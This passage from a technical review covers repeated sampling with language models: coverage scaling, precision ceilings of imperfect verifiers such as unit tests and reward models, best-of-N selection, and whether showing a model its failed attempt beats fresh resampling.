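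They tested the explanation on Brown and colleagues' data for Pythia models on MATH. Failure rates on individual problems fell exponentially with more attempts, and the distribution of success rates had the predicted concentration near zero. Jailbreaking, where the "problem" is to get a model to answer a harmful request, was a more telling case. For Llama 3 8B, the failure rate fell faster than any power law. Every prompt had succeeded within the sampling budget, so there was no group of near-impossible prompts to slow the decline.

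After 10,000 failures, a problem the model solves once in a million attempts looks the same as one it can never solve. This matters because a pure power law predicts that coverage will eventually reach 100%, whereas any impossible problems would always keep it below that.

### The same problems defeat other models

Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, compared two ways of calculating coverage from Brown and colleagues' MATH samples. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average success rate is 27%, which would imply 96% coverage after ten attempts if all the problems were equally hard. Using each problem's own success rate gives 61%. The model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

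A beta distribution with the mean and spread that Bay and Yearick report for the same model and problems does well at ten attempts, where it gives 59% coverage. At 10,000 attempts it gives about 94%, which is roughly 4 points too low, so it is less reliable for large numbers of attempts.

Giving some of the attempts to a different model may help only a little, because models tend to fail on the same problems. The success rates of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B have a correlation of 0.80 across the MATH problems, and there are 38 problems that each model solves less than 5% of the time. Mixing the two would add 5 points if their failures were independent, but the actual gain was 1.6. The two models are fairly similar and both date from 2024. A pair with very different training might do better, but Iyengar's estimates of the correlation for other pairs on MATH and CodeContests were also high,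 from 0.67 to 0.96.

Much stronger systems share failures too. Iyengar looked at 175 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software issues that human reviewers had screened. There were 26 issues that no system fixed, and 67 that fewer than 5% of the systems fixed. Some of those issues may have faulty tests, but either way, trying more systems of the same kind won't help much. Power laws that Iyengar fitted to small samples of the systems overestimated the coverage of the full pool by 0.5 to 3.6 points.

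Recent agents show the same pattern over a few attempts. In *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026), Qwen3.8-Max solved 22.8% of a large set of command-line tasks in one attempt and 27.9% in three. It solved no tasks in 20 of the 46 families. The first attempt had 685 successes and all three together had 1,422, so the two later attempts must have gone worse than the first. But even at the average success rate of about 16% per attempt, three attempts would have solved 40% of the tasks, rather than 27.9%, if all the tasks were equally hard.

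*SWE-Trail* (2026) examines why extra attempts can add so little by comparing five independent attempts at each of 300 software issues. Even when all five failed, the attempted repairs were often in the same places in the code, although the steps leading to them differed. The attempts can still be independent, because a model that strongly favors the wrong location will keep choosing it.

Training can raise or lower the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports that after reinforcement learning, a model's single-attempt success and its coverage at 256 samples can move in opposite directions. One likely reason is that training makes the model's usual approach more reliable and its unusual ones rarer. A model that scores better on one attempt may therefore be a worse choice for a system that can make hundreds of attempts.

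### A right answer that nobody picks out

Coverage is only useful if a method can find the correct answer among the wrong ones. On MATH, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to pick out the right answers with majority voting, a reward model, and votes weighted by the reward model's scores. The method that improved most over the same range went from 40.5% to 41.4%. In Iyengar's analysis of the data, majority voting stays near 43% while coverage reaches 98%.

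Voting stops improving because more samples only give a better estimate of which answer is most common. If that answer is wrong, extra samples make the wrong result more certain, even if a correct answer turns up once in a thousand samples. Bay and Yearick measured this on MATH-500 with 256 samples per problem from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. Coverage reached 88%, while voting accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples. The model was right more than half the time on only 20% of the problems, but voting also succeeded on many others because the wrong answers were scattered, leaving the right one as the most common.

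A reward model doesn't have this limit, because it can in principle give its highest score to a rare answer. Brown and colleagues tested only one reward model, from 2024, and its poor results are weak evidence about better scorers. Iyengar reports that a score combining many weak verifiers picked a correct answer for 86 to 93% of MATH-500 problems, choosing among 4 to 64 samples from a stronger Llama model.

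### Formal proof

Lean solves the selection problem in formal mathematics because it can identify one valid proof among thousands of failed attempts, regardless of how the model found it. Coverage therefore counts as success, provided that the formal statement is the right one.

*Pythagoras-Prover* (Leang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in the simplest way. Its 32-billion-parameter model writes a complete proof, Lean checks it, and the next attempt starts from scratch. An attempt counts only if it contains the original statement word for word and leaves no gaps. The test problems came from MiniF2F, a set of school competition problems, and PutnamBench, a set of 672 problems from an American university competition.

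| Attempts per problem | MiniF2F solved | PutnamBench solved (of 672) |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 89.8% | 48 |
| 64 | – | 59 |
| 1,024 | 92.6% | 88 |
| 2,048 | 93.0% | 93 |

On PutnamBench, going from 32 to 64 attempts per problem let the model solve 11 more problems. The next four doublings added about 7 each, and the last doubling, from 1,024 to 2,048 attempts, added 5. The model had still failed to solve 86% of the problems.

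A sound verifier can't make up for a generator that almost never produces a correct answer. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, another specialised prover, solves 84.6% of MiniF2F with 32 attempts at each problem. In *MathlibLemma* (2026), the same model had 16 attempts at each of 4,028 small results of the kind mathematicians use without comment, and it proved 13 of them.

Better generators have since made most of this sampling unnecessary on the older benchmarks. In *h1*, Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.5 one long attempt at each of the 672 PutnamBench problems, with Lean's error messages after every edit, and it solved 670. In *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification*, Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) report that a system in which many copies of a model share the work solved 669. On their own harder test, the same system proved 1,054 of 2,000 statements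 about the behaviour of real programs.

Moalla and colleagues then gave the last two PutnamBench problems eight new attempts each. Seven of the eight attempts at one problem succeeded, but the benchmark's maintainers had corrected its formal statement in the meantime, which may explain the earlier failure. One attempt at the other problem succeeded. At a success rate of one in eight, eight attempts have about a 66% chance of producing at least one proof, so finding one was moderately lucky. The extra attempts cost an estimated $5,800, nearly as much as the original run over all 672 problems.

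These results also show that the number of attempts has become a poor measure of effort. For Leang and colleagues, an attempt is a single piece of text, while in *h1* it can include more than a thousand rounds of work and last 95 hours, and the model can switch approaches along the way. Moalla and colleagues used Gemini 3.1 Pro to compare longer attempts with more attempts on five research problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. A single long attempt reached an average success rate of 82.5% for $138 per problem, including the cost of failures. Groups of three attempts cost $202 per problem to reach the same rate, although at larger budgets repeated attempts reached higher success rates.

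## What happens when the verifier accepts wrong answers?

Unit tests, reward models and language models acting as judges all accept some wrong answers, unlike Lean. With these verifiers, verified success eventually stops rising, even with more attempts.

### From coverage to verified success

Suppose the generator solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, and the verifier has a true positive rate t and a false positive rate f. A single attempt produces a right answer that the verifier accepts with probability

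a = tp

and an accepted answer of either kind with probability

s = a + f(1 − p)

Suppose the system draws N answers and submits one of the accepted ones at random, or nothing if the verifier rejects them all. By the same argument as for coverage, the verifier accepts at least one answer with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N. Each accepted answer is right with probability a/s, regardless of how many others there are, so a random pick among them is also right with probability a/s. Verified success is the product of the two:

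S_N = (a/s)(1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar proves this formula and a longer version for several generators. The formula also covers a system that stops at the first accepted answer. As N grows, the second factor approaches 1, so verified success approaches the precision, a/s, or the share of accepted answers that are right. This limit is the precision ceiling.

If 10% of a model's answers are correct, and the verifier accepts 90% of the correct answers and 5% of the wrong ones, then it accepts 13.5% of all answers. Correct answers make up 9 of those 13.5 percentage points, so the ceiling on accuracy is 67%. Reducing the share of wrong answers accepted from 5% to 1% raises the ceiling to 91%.

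| Attempts | Coverage | Verified success, f = 5% | f = 1% | f = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 65% | 51% | 59% | 61% |
| 30 | 96% | 66% | 87% | 94% |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 67% | 91% | over 99.9% |

With few attempts, the false positive rate hardly matters. Iyengar proves that false acceptances can lower verified success by at most the number of attempts times the false positive rate (Nf). The verifiers with false positive rates of 5% and 1% are 8 points apart after 10 attempts and 24 points apart after 100.

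*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tested how well a verifier's precision predicts the benefit of resampling. It paired 12 language models as generators with the same 12 as verifiers and let each generator try up to ten times, until the verifier accepted an answer. An estimate of the gain, calculated from the precision of a single round of verdicts, predicted the real gain across the 144 pairs. The correlation was much stronger with ten attempts than with three, as expected, because the estimate describes the gain in the limit of many attempts.

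### Two kinds of error, two kinds of damage

The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. Among accepted answers, the odds of right to wrong are

(p / (1 − p)) × (t / f)

In the example, the generator's odds are 1 to 9 and t/f is 18. Multiplying them gives odds of 2 to 1, or 67%. Only the ratio t/f matters, so halving t lowers the ceiling as much as doubling f. But t usually has much less room to improve. Raising t from 0.9 to 1 lifts the ceiling from 67% to 69%, while lowering f to zero lifts it to 100%.

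GPT-4's verdicts on Game of 24 show the same imbalance. In Stechly and colleagues' tests, GPT-4 accepted fewer wrong answers and more right ones when it reasoned step by step. For a puzzle that the generator solves 5% of the time, these two changes together raise the ceiling from 29% to 96%. Accepting more right answers would have raised it only to 33% on its own, while accepting fewer wrong ones would have raised it to 95%.

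If f is zero, false rejections only increase the number of attempts needed. A verifier that accepts 45% of right answers and no wrong ones needs about twice as many attempts as one that accepts 90%, but the success rate eventually reaches 100% with either. False rejections do lower the success rate when a system gets only one attempt. In Iyengar's analysis of a software agent on SWE-bench Verified, a language model judged each patch (a proposed change to the code), and the system submitted only patches that scored at least 0.5. With one attempt per issue, this filter lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent had no second patch to submit when the judge rejected a good one.

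More attempts can't help if the verifier rejects every correct answer to a problem. Then t and the ceiling are both zero, and any answer the system submits is wrong. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, raise this possibility but leave open whether it occurs in practice.

A software test may demand a detail that the description of the fault never mentions, so a correct repair fails unless it happens to include that detail. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes an OpenAI audit of 138 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that found such tests. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) loosened the suspect requirement in tasks of this kind and regraded patches that had failed; 64% or 72% of them then passed, depending on the version of the method. However, 32% of regraded patches also passed on tasks with no suspect requirement,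 so some of the newly passing patches probably passed because the test was easier, not because they were correct.

### How many wrong answers get through?

Studies of software tests usually report the share of accepted patches that are wrong (1 minus the precision) rather than f. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified in which this share averaged 7.8%.

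The share of accepted answers found to be wrong depends on how hard researchers look for errors. *SWE-ABS* (2026) attributes false acceptances to tests that never run the changed code and to tests that run it but check its behaviour too superficially. To find superficial checks, the method generates plausible but wrong patches that pass the existing tests, then writes new tests to reject them. According to *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, the strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 patches that had passed before, or 19.8%. Some of the rejected patches may be correct. The SWE-ABS developers had already revised or removed new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks after finding that those tests were tied to details of the reference solution.

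Programming contests tend to have stricter tests because their organisers write them to catch wrong programs. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) checked 216 repairs that had passed the tests of LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, and found that 4 (1.85%) were wrong. It also cites 6.5% from another sample of 101.

None of these figures applies to harder problems, because precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, falls as the solve rate falls, even if the verifier stays the same. *Compute-Bounded Security Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a checker that accepts 90% of right proposals and 1% of wrong ones. If 1% of the proposals are right, only about 48% of the accepted ones are right.

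By the odds formula, if t is 90% and nine in ten accepted answers should be right, f can be at most about a tenth of p. For a problem that the generator solves once in 1,000 attempts, the verifier can accept no more than about one in 10,000 wrong answers. Very large numbers of attempts would otherwise be most useful on such problems, but few verifiers outside formal proof are likely to be that strict.

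A single false positive rate for a benchmark can also be misleading. Iyengar ran 80,403 programs from CodeContests against the problems' public tests and then against the full set of tests. On most problems the public tests accepted no wrong programs, but on a few they accepted a large share. A benchmark's ceiling is the average of its problems' ceilings. In the example above, if f is zero on half the problems and 10% on the other half, the average ceiling is 75%, although the average f is still 5%. If the high rates are mainly on the hardest problems, the ceiling can be much lower.

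### Strict and lenient thresholds

When a verifier gives scores, t and f depend on the threshold its user chooses. A higher threshold lowers both rates. The ROC curve shows t for each value of f.

Suppose a lenient threshold accepts 90% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, as in the first example, and a strict threshold accepts 50% and 1%. The strict threshold rejects half of the right answers, but it raises t/f from 18 to 50 and the ceiling from 67% to 85%. A system that stops at the first accepted answer also takes longer with the strict threshold, because it needs 1/s attempts on average, or about 17 instead of 7.

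Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, worked out how the whole curve determines accuracy. The ratio t/f is the slope of a straight line from the origin of the graph to the chosen point on the curve. As the threshold rises, that point moves towards the origin. If the curve starts at the origin with slope m, accuracy approaches

mp / (mp + 1 − p)

If the curve instead starts above the origin, some right answers score higher than any wrong answer ever does, and accuracy can reach 100%.

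Performance at small budgets depends on the opposite end of the curve, where the threshold lets nearly everything through. The two ends can have different shapes, so early results don't reliably predict performance in the limit of large budgets. Dorner and colleagues prove that even when the curve has the usual concave shape (it keeps getting flatter), the same early gains can be followed by no further improvement or by eventual perfection. They saw a milder version of this on GSM8K with Qwen3-1.7B as the generator, where the 4-billion- and 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 models did equally well as verifiers at small budgets but not at larger ones.

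Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*, derive the same limit in a different form. They write the shortfall from 100% as

(1 − p)(1 − pJ/s)

where J, known as Youden's index, is t − f. This might suggest choosing the verifier with the highest J, but s changes too. The lenient threshold above has a J of 0.85 and the strict one only 0.49, and the strict one still has the higher ceiling.

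They mainly study what happens when there is a limit on how far the submitted answers can depart from the generator's usual output. When the limit is tight, submitting the first accepted answer violates it, so they propose a method that sometimes submits a rejected answer. As the limit loosens, the shortfall from the best permitted result first grows, then may shrink if the verifier is accurate enough, and finally levels off.

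### Submitting the top score

Best-of-N picks the highest-scoring answer instead of applying a threshold, so with a large N only the top of the scale matters. Iyengar shows that verified success approaches the share of top-scored answers that are right. Suppose a judge gives whole-number scores up to 10, and awards a 10 to 30% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones. With p at 10%, best-of-N approaches 77%. If 5% of wrong answers also get a 10, it approaches 40%, however well the judge separates answers further down the scale.

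With only two answers, the whole scale matters. Dorner and colleagues' formula for the gain over a single answer simplifies to

p(1 − p)(2A − 1)

where A is the probability that a random right answer scores higher than a random wrong one. The second answer therefore helps whenever A is above one half. This leaves room for a scorer that helps at first and does harm later.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, analyse when this happens. They treat best-of-N as a contest between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, right answers may have a higher average while wrong answers have a wider spread. A large sample then contains a few wrong answers with extreme scores, and accuracy eventually falls towards zero. The wrong answers catch up at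 roughly

n* = exp((μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²))

where μ_c and μ_w are the average scores of right and wrong answers, and σ_c and σ_w are their standard deviations. Suppose the averages are 1 point apart and right answers have a standard deviation of 1. If the figure for wrong answers is 1.5, n* is about 7. At 1.3 it is about 260, and at 1.2 about 270,000. The turning point is so sensitive to the spread that a rough estimate of the spread is of little use for predicting it.

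To see whether real scores look like this, Yano and colleagues ran six reward models on Brown and colleagues' samples of 10,000 answers per problem. Right answers had higher average scores, and wrong answers often had the wider spread. In some settings, accuracy rose and then fell as samples were added. In others it kept rising, but often much more slowly than coverage. They also tested a rule that estimates the two bell curves from the scores alone and stops sampling once n* has passed. For a reward model especially prone to this fall in accuracy, the rule improved accuracy on the cases where extra samples lowered it, and used fewer samples.

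A fixed threshold avoids this decline on any single problem, since S_N never falls as N grows. Dorner and colleagues prove that best-of-N also avoids it if the ROC curve is concave. Both methods then approach the same limit as N grows and the threshold gets stricter, but a threshold does at least as well for the same average number of attempts. Their experiments on GSM8K and MATH-500 also show this advantage, which disappears at larger budgets. With a threshold, however, the number of attempts isn't known in advance, and the attempts are harder to run in parallel.

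If the number of attempts is fixed, stopping early saves nothing, and picking the attempt with the top score can work better. On SWE-bench Verified, Iyengar found that this beat every threshold tested when there were at least two attempts per issue. The best method also depends on the task. Choosing answers by the combined score of many weak verifiers, which did so well on MATH-500, reached only about 43% accuracy on GPQA (graduate-level science questions), while picking an answer that had passed a single judge call reached 46 to 49%.

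Another option is to discard some wrong answers before scoring the rest. In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) have a small model write code to recheck the calculations in each answer, drop the answers that fail, and rank the remainder with a reward model. They prove that, for a simplified generator that is right half the time, rejecting more wrong answers always raises the success rate of best-of-N when N is at least 2. On MATH, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with this method outperformed an 8-billion-parameter one.

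### Can a weak model catch up by sampling more?

If every model could reach the same maximum accuracy, a cheap model with enough attempts could replace an expensive one. Stroebl and colleagues tested this on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. They used the original unit tests as the verifier, then checked whether accepted programs were correct with the much larger test sets of HumanEval+ and MBPP+. For most models, they had at least 200 samples per task on HumanEval+ and at least 50 on MBPP+.

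One HumanEval task asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. The model CodeGen-6B wrote a program that also removed the decimal part of each number. The program passed the original tests, which used only whole numbers, but failed the extended ones.

The weaker a model was on a single attempt, the more of its accepted programs were wrong. The relationship was close to a straight line across several families of models. This gives a simple condition under which a weak model can never catch up:

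P_strong(correct) > P_weak(correct | accepted)

The right-hand side is the weak model's precision ceiling, averaged over tasks. If a strong model's success rate on one attempt is higher than this, the weak model cannot match it with any number of attempts, given that verifier and random choice among accepted answers. In the first worked example, the weak model could never match a strong model that is right 70% of the time. On both benchmarks, Stroebl and colleagues found several models that could never match GPT-4o's success rate on one attempt.

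Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. Stroebl and colleagues found that the original tests had a precision below 90% on 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks they analysed. The study provides less evidence about well-tested software, and none about verifiers that reject right answers, because the researchers removed tasks on which the original tests had done so. They also found that the wrong programs were less likely than correct ones to follow instructions about naming, comments and line length.

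### Why stronger models can fool tests more often

Iyengar's replication appears to show the opposite result. Across 17 models on HumanEval, the false positive rate rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. The rank correlation between the two was 0.97 (1 means the orderings match exactly). It was 0.95 across 10 models on MBPP, and the ordering was the same on CodeContests.

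Both results can be true because the two studies measured different things. Stroebl and colleagues plotted the share of accepted programs that were wrong, while Iyengar calculated the share of wrong programs that the tests accepted. Suppose Vicuna-7B solved 10% of tasks and GPT-4o solved 90%, and the tests accepted every right program. In 1,000 attempts, Vicuna would have 100 right programs and about 14 wrong ones accepted, so 12% of its accepted programs would be wrong. GPT-4o would have 900 right programs and 31 wrong ones accepted, so 3% of its accepted programs would be wrong. A strong model makes fewer mistakes, but the tests accept a larger share of them, probably because they are subtler.

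For verifiers that give scores, the pattern has a simpler cause, which is that they score a larger model's answers higher whether those answers are right or wrong. Iyengar used 19 reward models to score MATH-500 answers from Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters. With one fixed threshold for both models, the larger model's wrong answers passed more often under 16 of the 19 reward models. When Iyengar instead set a separate threshold for each model so that 90% of its right answers passed, that number fell to 9, as would be expected by chance.

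An acceptance threshold chosen for one generator may be too lenient for a better one. Adjusting the threshold can fix this for a reward model, but unit tests have no threshold, so the only remedy is better tests.

### When a wrong answer is worse than none

So far a wrong submission has counted the same as no submission. In practice, a program with a hidden bug can do more harm than an admission of failure. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong one costs c, and submitting nothing is worth 0. For a single problem the expected value is

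(a/s − c(1 − a/s)) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The first factor doesn't depend on N. If it is positive, more attempts are always better, ignoring compute. If it is negative, it is best not to try at all. With a precision of 67%, the break-even point is c = 2.

A mixture of problems can have a best number of attempts somewhere in between. Easy problems usually get an accepted answer within a few attempts, so the ones that remain are mostly hard, and an accepted answer to a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. In their model, 58% of tasks are easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and the rest are hard, with a solve rate of 13%. The tests accept every right program and 25% of wrong ones. With these numbers, each attempt adds the following shares of all tasks:

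| Attempt | Right answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% |
| 2 | 8.5% | 6.1% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 3.9% |

If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, a second attempt is still worthwhile but a third isn't. If it does twice as much harm, one attempt is best. If it does ten times as much, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average.

Stroebl and colleagues found much the same with real samples. They drew up to 200 programs per task in 1,000 random orders and gave each accepted program a reward or a penalty. With a penalty four times the reward, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models compared. At other penalties, it was often, but not always, below 10. For the Code Llama and Command models, the share of wrong programs rose only slowly with more attempts, and the best number could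 be much higher. The researchers had no explanation for the difference.

These low numbers depend heavily on how often the tests accept wrong programs. In the model of Llama 3.1 8B, only 37% of accepted answers to hard tasks are right, so continuing on those tasks loses value once the penalty for an error exceeds 0.6 times the reward for a right answer. If the tests accepted 1% of wrong programs instead of 25%, 94% of accepted answers would be right, and continuing would be worthwhile until the penalty reached about 15 times the reward.

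## Does showing a model its failed attempt beat starting again?

When a model fails, reads the test output and then succeeds, the feedback may not be the reason, because extra attempts often succeed without any feedback. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (Verma, 2026), a small code model solved 56.6% of a set of programming problems on its first attempt and 68.8% after up to eight retries with test output. When it received only the original prompt for each retry, it solved 74.9%. Retrying with feedback was therefore about 12 points better than a single attempt, but 6 points worse than the same number of fresh attempts.

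The proper control is therefore blind resampling at an equal budget. Counting attempts is the simplest way to set that budget, but it favors feedback because it ignores the extra text. Counting tokens is fairer but takes more work. Another useful control is a placebo prompt that includes the failed program but no information about what went wrong, much like the binary feedback in Stechly and colleagues' puzzles.

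### Repair trees

Olausson, Inala and colleagues (2023), in *Is Self-Repair a Silver Bullet for Code Generation?*, compared repair with fresh sampling for Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They used problems from HumanEval and from APPS, a collection of Python puzzles ranging from introductory to competition level. The model first wrote several independent drafts, and the researchers ran each one against the problem's full set of tests. For every failed draft, the model received the program and the error message, explained the bug and wrote one or more repairs. The researchers called the drafts, explanations and repairs together a repair tree, and compared a tree containing k programs with k fresh samples.

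Repairing a failed attempt is better than starting again only if the repair is more likely to succeed than a fresh draft. Olausson and colleagues found that the two success rates tend to rise together, because when a failed attempt is easy to repair, the problem is usually also easy to solve from scratch.

The gains from repair were therefore modest. Repair beat fresh sampling by up to 8% in relative terms with GPT-4 on APPS, and by up to 10% with Code Llama on HumanEval. GPT-3.5 gained almost nothing on APPS overall, but up to 34% on the competition problems. With small budgets, repair often matched fresh sampling or did worse.

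The benefit of repair also depended on how attempts were divided between new drafts and repairs. On APPS, GPT-4 did 5% better than fresh sampling when it made ten drafts and repaired each once, but 3% worse when it made two drafts and repaired each ten times. This is probably because some drafts are close to a solution and others can't be repaired. Suppose half of all failed drafts can be repaired, with a 40% chance per try, and the other half never can. Two failed drafts with ten repairs each give about a 75% chance of success, while eleven failed drafts with one repair each give 91%, with 11 repairs instead of 20.

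Better critiques helped more. When a stronger model, GPT-4, explained the bugs, the weaker model's repairs beat both fresh sampling and self-repair at every budget. These budgets count programs and leave out GPT-4's higher price. A user who can pay for GPT-4's explanations could also pay for GPT-4 to write the program.

Even GPT-4 repaired its programs more often with human critiques than with its own. Sixteen programmers explained the faults in 40 of its failed programs, with two explanations per program, and GPT-4 then wrote 25 repairs from each explanation. The share of successful repairs rose from 33.3% with its own explanations to 52.6% with the human ones. On competition problems it rose from 3.7% to 14.7%. GPT-4 was probably not just copying code, because only 2 of the 80 human explanations contained more than a single line of it. The explanations differed more in accuracy, with 32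 of GPT-4's 80 plainly wrong, against 7 of the human ones. However, the experiment did not compare either kind of critique with fresh attempts at the same problems.

### Separating the program from the feedback

Verma tested three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder on the 378 problems of MBPP+. Each model tried every problem once at temperature 0, then retried the ones it failed up to eight times at temperature 0.8. Every kind of retry used the same temperature, which avoids a possible problem with the GPT-4 puzzle experiments, where the feedback loops may have produced too little variety.

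The retries differed only in what followed the original prompt. Blind resampling added nothing. The placebo added the failed program and a notice that it was incorrect. Real feedback added the failed program and the test output, which included the failing input, the expected result and the actual result. In the last condition, the model also had to diagnose the failure in prose before rewriting the program. The table gives the share of problems solved, with the number of tokens written in brackets.

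| Condition | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt only | 56.6% | 59.8% | 70.9% |
| Blind resampling | 74.9% (63,000) | 77.8% (76,000) | 82.0% (49,000) |
| Program and notice | 68.8% (90,000) | 70.9% (89,000) | 80.2% (59,000) |
| Program and test output | 68.8% (129,000) | 73.5% (84,000) | 81.0% (55,000) |
| The same, with diagnosis | 68.8% (345,000) | 74.3% (284,000) | 82.8% (122,000) |

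Adding the failed program and a bare notice that it had failed lowered the two smaller models' scores by 6 to 7 points, too much to be chance. The 7B model's score fell by about 2 points, which could be chance. Replacing the bare notice with real test output raised the three models' scores by 0, 2.6 and 0.8 points, none of which was statistically significant.

Verma summarises resampling as using 2.5 to 5.5 times fewer tokens, but that range applies only to the comparison with written diagnosis. Compared with plain test output, resampling generated about half as many tokens at 1.5B and about 10% fewer at the larger sizes. Resampling also uses fewer input tokens, which these counts exclude.

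### Anchoring

Verma attributes the harm from showing a model its failed program to anchoring, the model's tendency to produce a near copy of that program. Verma measured how similar the text of each program was to the next attempt, on a scale where 1 means identical. The average similarity was 0.30 to 0.38 higher when the model could see its previous program. Near copies, with a similarity above 0.95, made up 33 to 68% of those retries, compared with 2 to 14% under blind resampling.

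If most near copies repeat the original mistake, a model that uses half of its eight retries on them effectively has only about four. However, the measure doesn't distinguish a useless copy from a good repair, since changing one character may be enough to fix a program.

Another possible explanation is that small models handle long prompts poorly. To test this, Verma added two programs that solved other problems to the prompt. This changed the success rate by at most 2.4 points in either direction, and never significantly. This is reasonable but not conclusive evidence against the idea, because the added programs were correct and the model was making a first attempt rather than a retry.

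Asking for a diagnosis reduced the similarity by 0.04 to 0.12, and at 3B and 7B it gave the best result of the conditions that showed the program. But at 1.5B the similarity fell by 0.11 and the success rate didn't change, so anchoring, at least as measured here, is probably not the whole explanation.

The penalty also appeared in DeepSeek-Coder, a second family of models, and in an uncompressed version of the smallest Qwen model (the main experiments used compressed models). Across all six configurations, models that solved more problems on the first attempt had a smaller penalty, with a correlation of 0.96. Verma concludes that anchoring harms performance by committing the model to a bad first attempt, and that this harm fades as first attempts improve.

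Part of that correlation is arithmetic. Only failed problems get a retry, so a model with few failures has little to lose. Dividing each penalty by the share of problems that the model had failed removes this effect:

| Model | Solved on first attempt | Penalty, all problems | Penalty, failed problems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 1.3B | 20.1% | 13.8 points | 17 points |
| Qwen 1.5B, uncompressed | 56.1% | 7.9 | 18 |
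| Qwen 1.5B | 56.6% | 6.1 | 14 |
| Qwen 3B | 59.8% | 6.9 | 17 |
| DeepSeek 6.7B | 60.8% | 4.5 | 11 |
| Qwen 7B | 70.9% | 1.9 | 7 |

The penalty per failed problem is nearly the same across the four smaller configurations, even though their first-attempt success ranges from 20% to 60%. It is lower only for the two largest models. The penalty may well disappear as models improve, but the evidence for that is weaker than the correlation suggests.

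### Problems that eight samples had not solved

İşcan (2026), in *Falsification, Not Exposure*, looked only at cases where resampling had already failed. Three models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters each made eight attempts at problems from HumanEval+ and MBPP+. The 290 cases studied were model-problem pairs in which all eight attempts failed the basic tests. Every condition then allowed four new attempts, and a case counted as solved if one passed both the basic tests and a further set that never appeared in any prompt.

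| Added to the original problem | Cases solved (of 290) |
|---|---|
| Nothing (blind resampling) | 26 |
| Failed program | 8 |
| Failed program and generic advice | 11 |
| Failed program and the tests it failed | 26 |
| The failed tests without the program | 15 |

The generic advice was the placebo, with the same layout and number of bullet points as the list of failed tests but nothing specific to the problem. Real test results beat it by 15 cases, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.004 after correction for multiple tests).

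Every prompt with a failed program also contained an instruction to write a corrected, different solution. When İşcan added that instruction to blind resampling, the model solved 23 cases, so the instruction was not the main reason that showing the failed program hurt results. The main cause was either the program itself or the length it added to the prompt.

When the model was shown the failed tests but not the program, it solved 11 fewer cases than with blind resampling. The difference is about 1.9 standard errors, so it could be chance. If it is real, anchoring on the failed program can't explain it, because the model wasn't shown the program.

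Blind resampling and showing the model its program with the failed tests each solved 26 cases, but they had only six of those cases in common, so each solved 20 that the other missed. Running both would have solved 46, but with eight attempts instead of four, and a second round of blind resampling would also have found some new solutions. The data are compatible with either method being ahead by up to 4.4 percentage points, which is a large difference when each succeeds only 9% of the time.

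Although the two methods tied overall, İşcan noticed afterwards that the results varied with the quality of the best earlier program. When that program had passed at least a third of the basic tests, showing it to the model with its failed tests solved 10 more cases than resampling, but when it had passed none, this solved 8 fewer. This would make sense if the model can repair a nearly correct program but gets stuck when it starts from a hopeless one.

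A new run on 69 of the nearly correct cases gave weaker support. The model solved 6 more cases when shown the program and its failed tests than when resampling (p = 0.07), but only 1 more than with the placebo. Any benefit seems to have come from the nearly correct program rather than the test results. In a separate follow-up, a description of how the program behaved when run also beat its placebo by only 1 case.

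### Do test results beat a placebo?

Both papers found that showing small models only their failed program made them less likely to succeed, and that no form of feedback clearly beat blind resampling. İşcan found in the main experiment that real test results helped more than a placebo, but Verma found no measurable difference.

The difference in placebos doesn't explain the conflict. Verma's placebo was the failed program with a notice, which is closest to İşcan's condition with the failed program alone. Test results beat that condition by 18 cases, a larger margin than over the generic advice.

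Statistical power probably explains more. In Verma's six configurations, test output tied with the notice once and led by 0.8 to 2.6 points in the other five. Each lead is too small to count on its own, but together they suggest a modest benefit. At 3B, the lead is about 6.5 points over failed problems only, close to the 6.2 points that 18 of 290 cases represent. İşcan's prompts also listed up to six failed tests, and the cases were harder.

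İşcan's own result is also uncertain. In a separate sample of 60 cases, the placebo beat real test results, but the outcomes differed in only four cases, three in favour of the placebo, so this is weak evidence by itself. The follow-ups that tied with their placebos are more of a concern.

### Larger models

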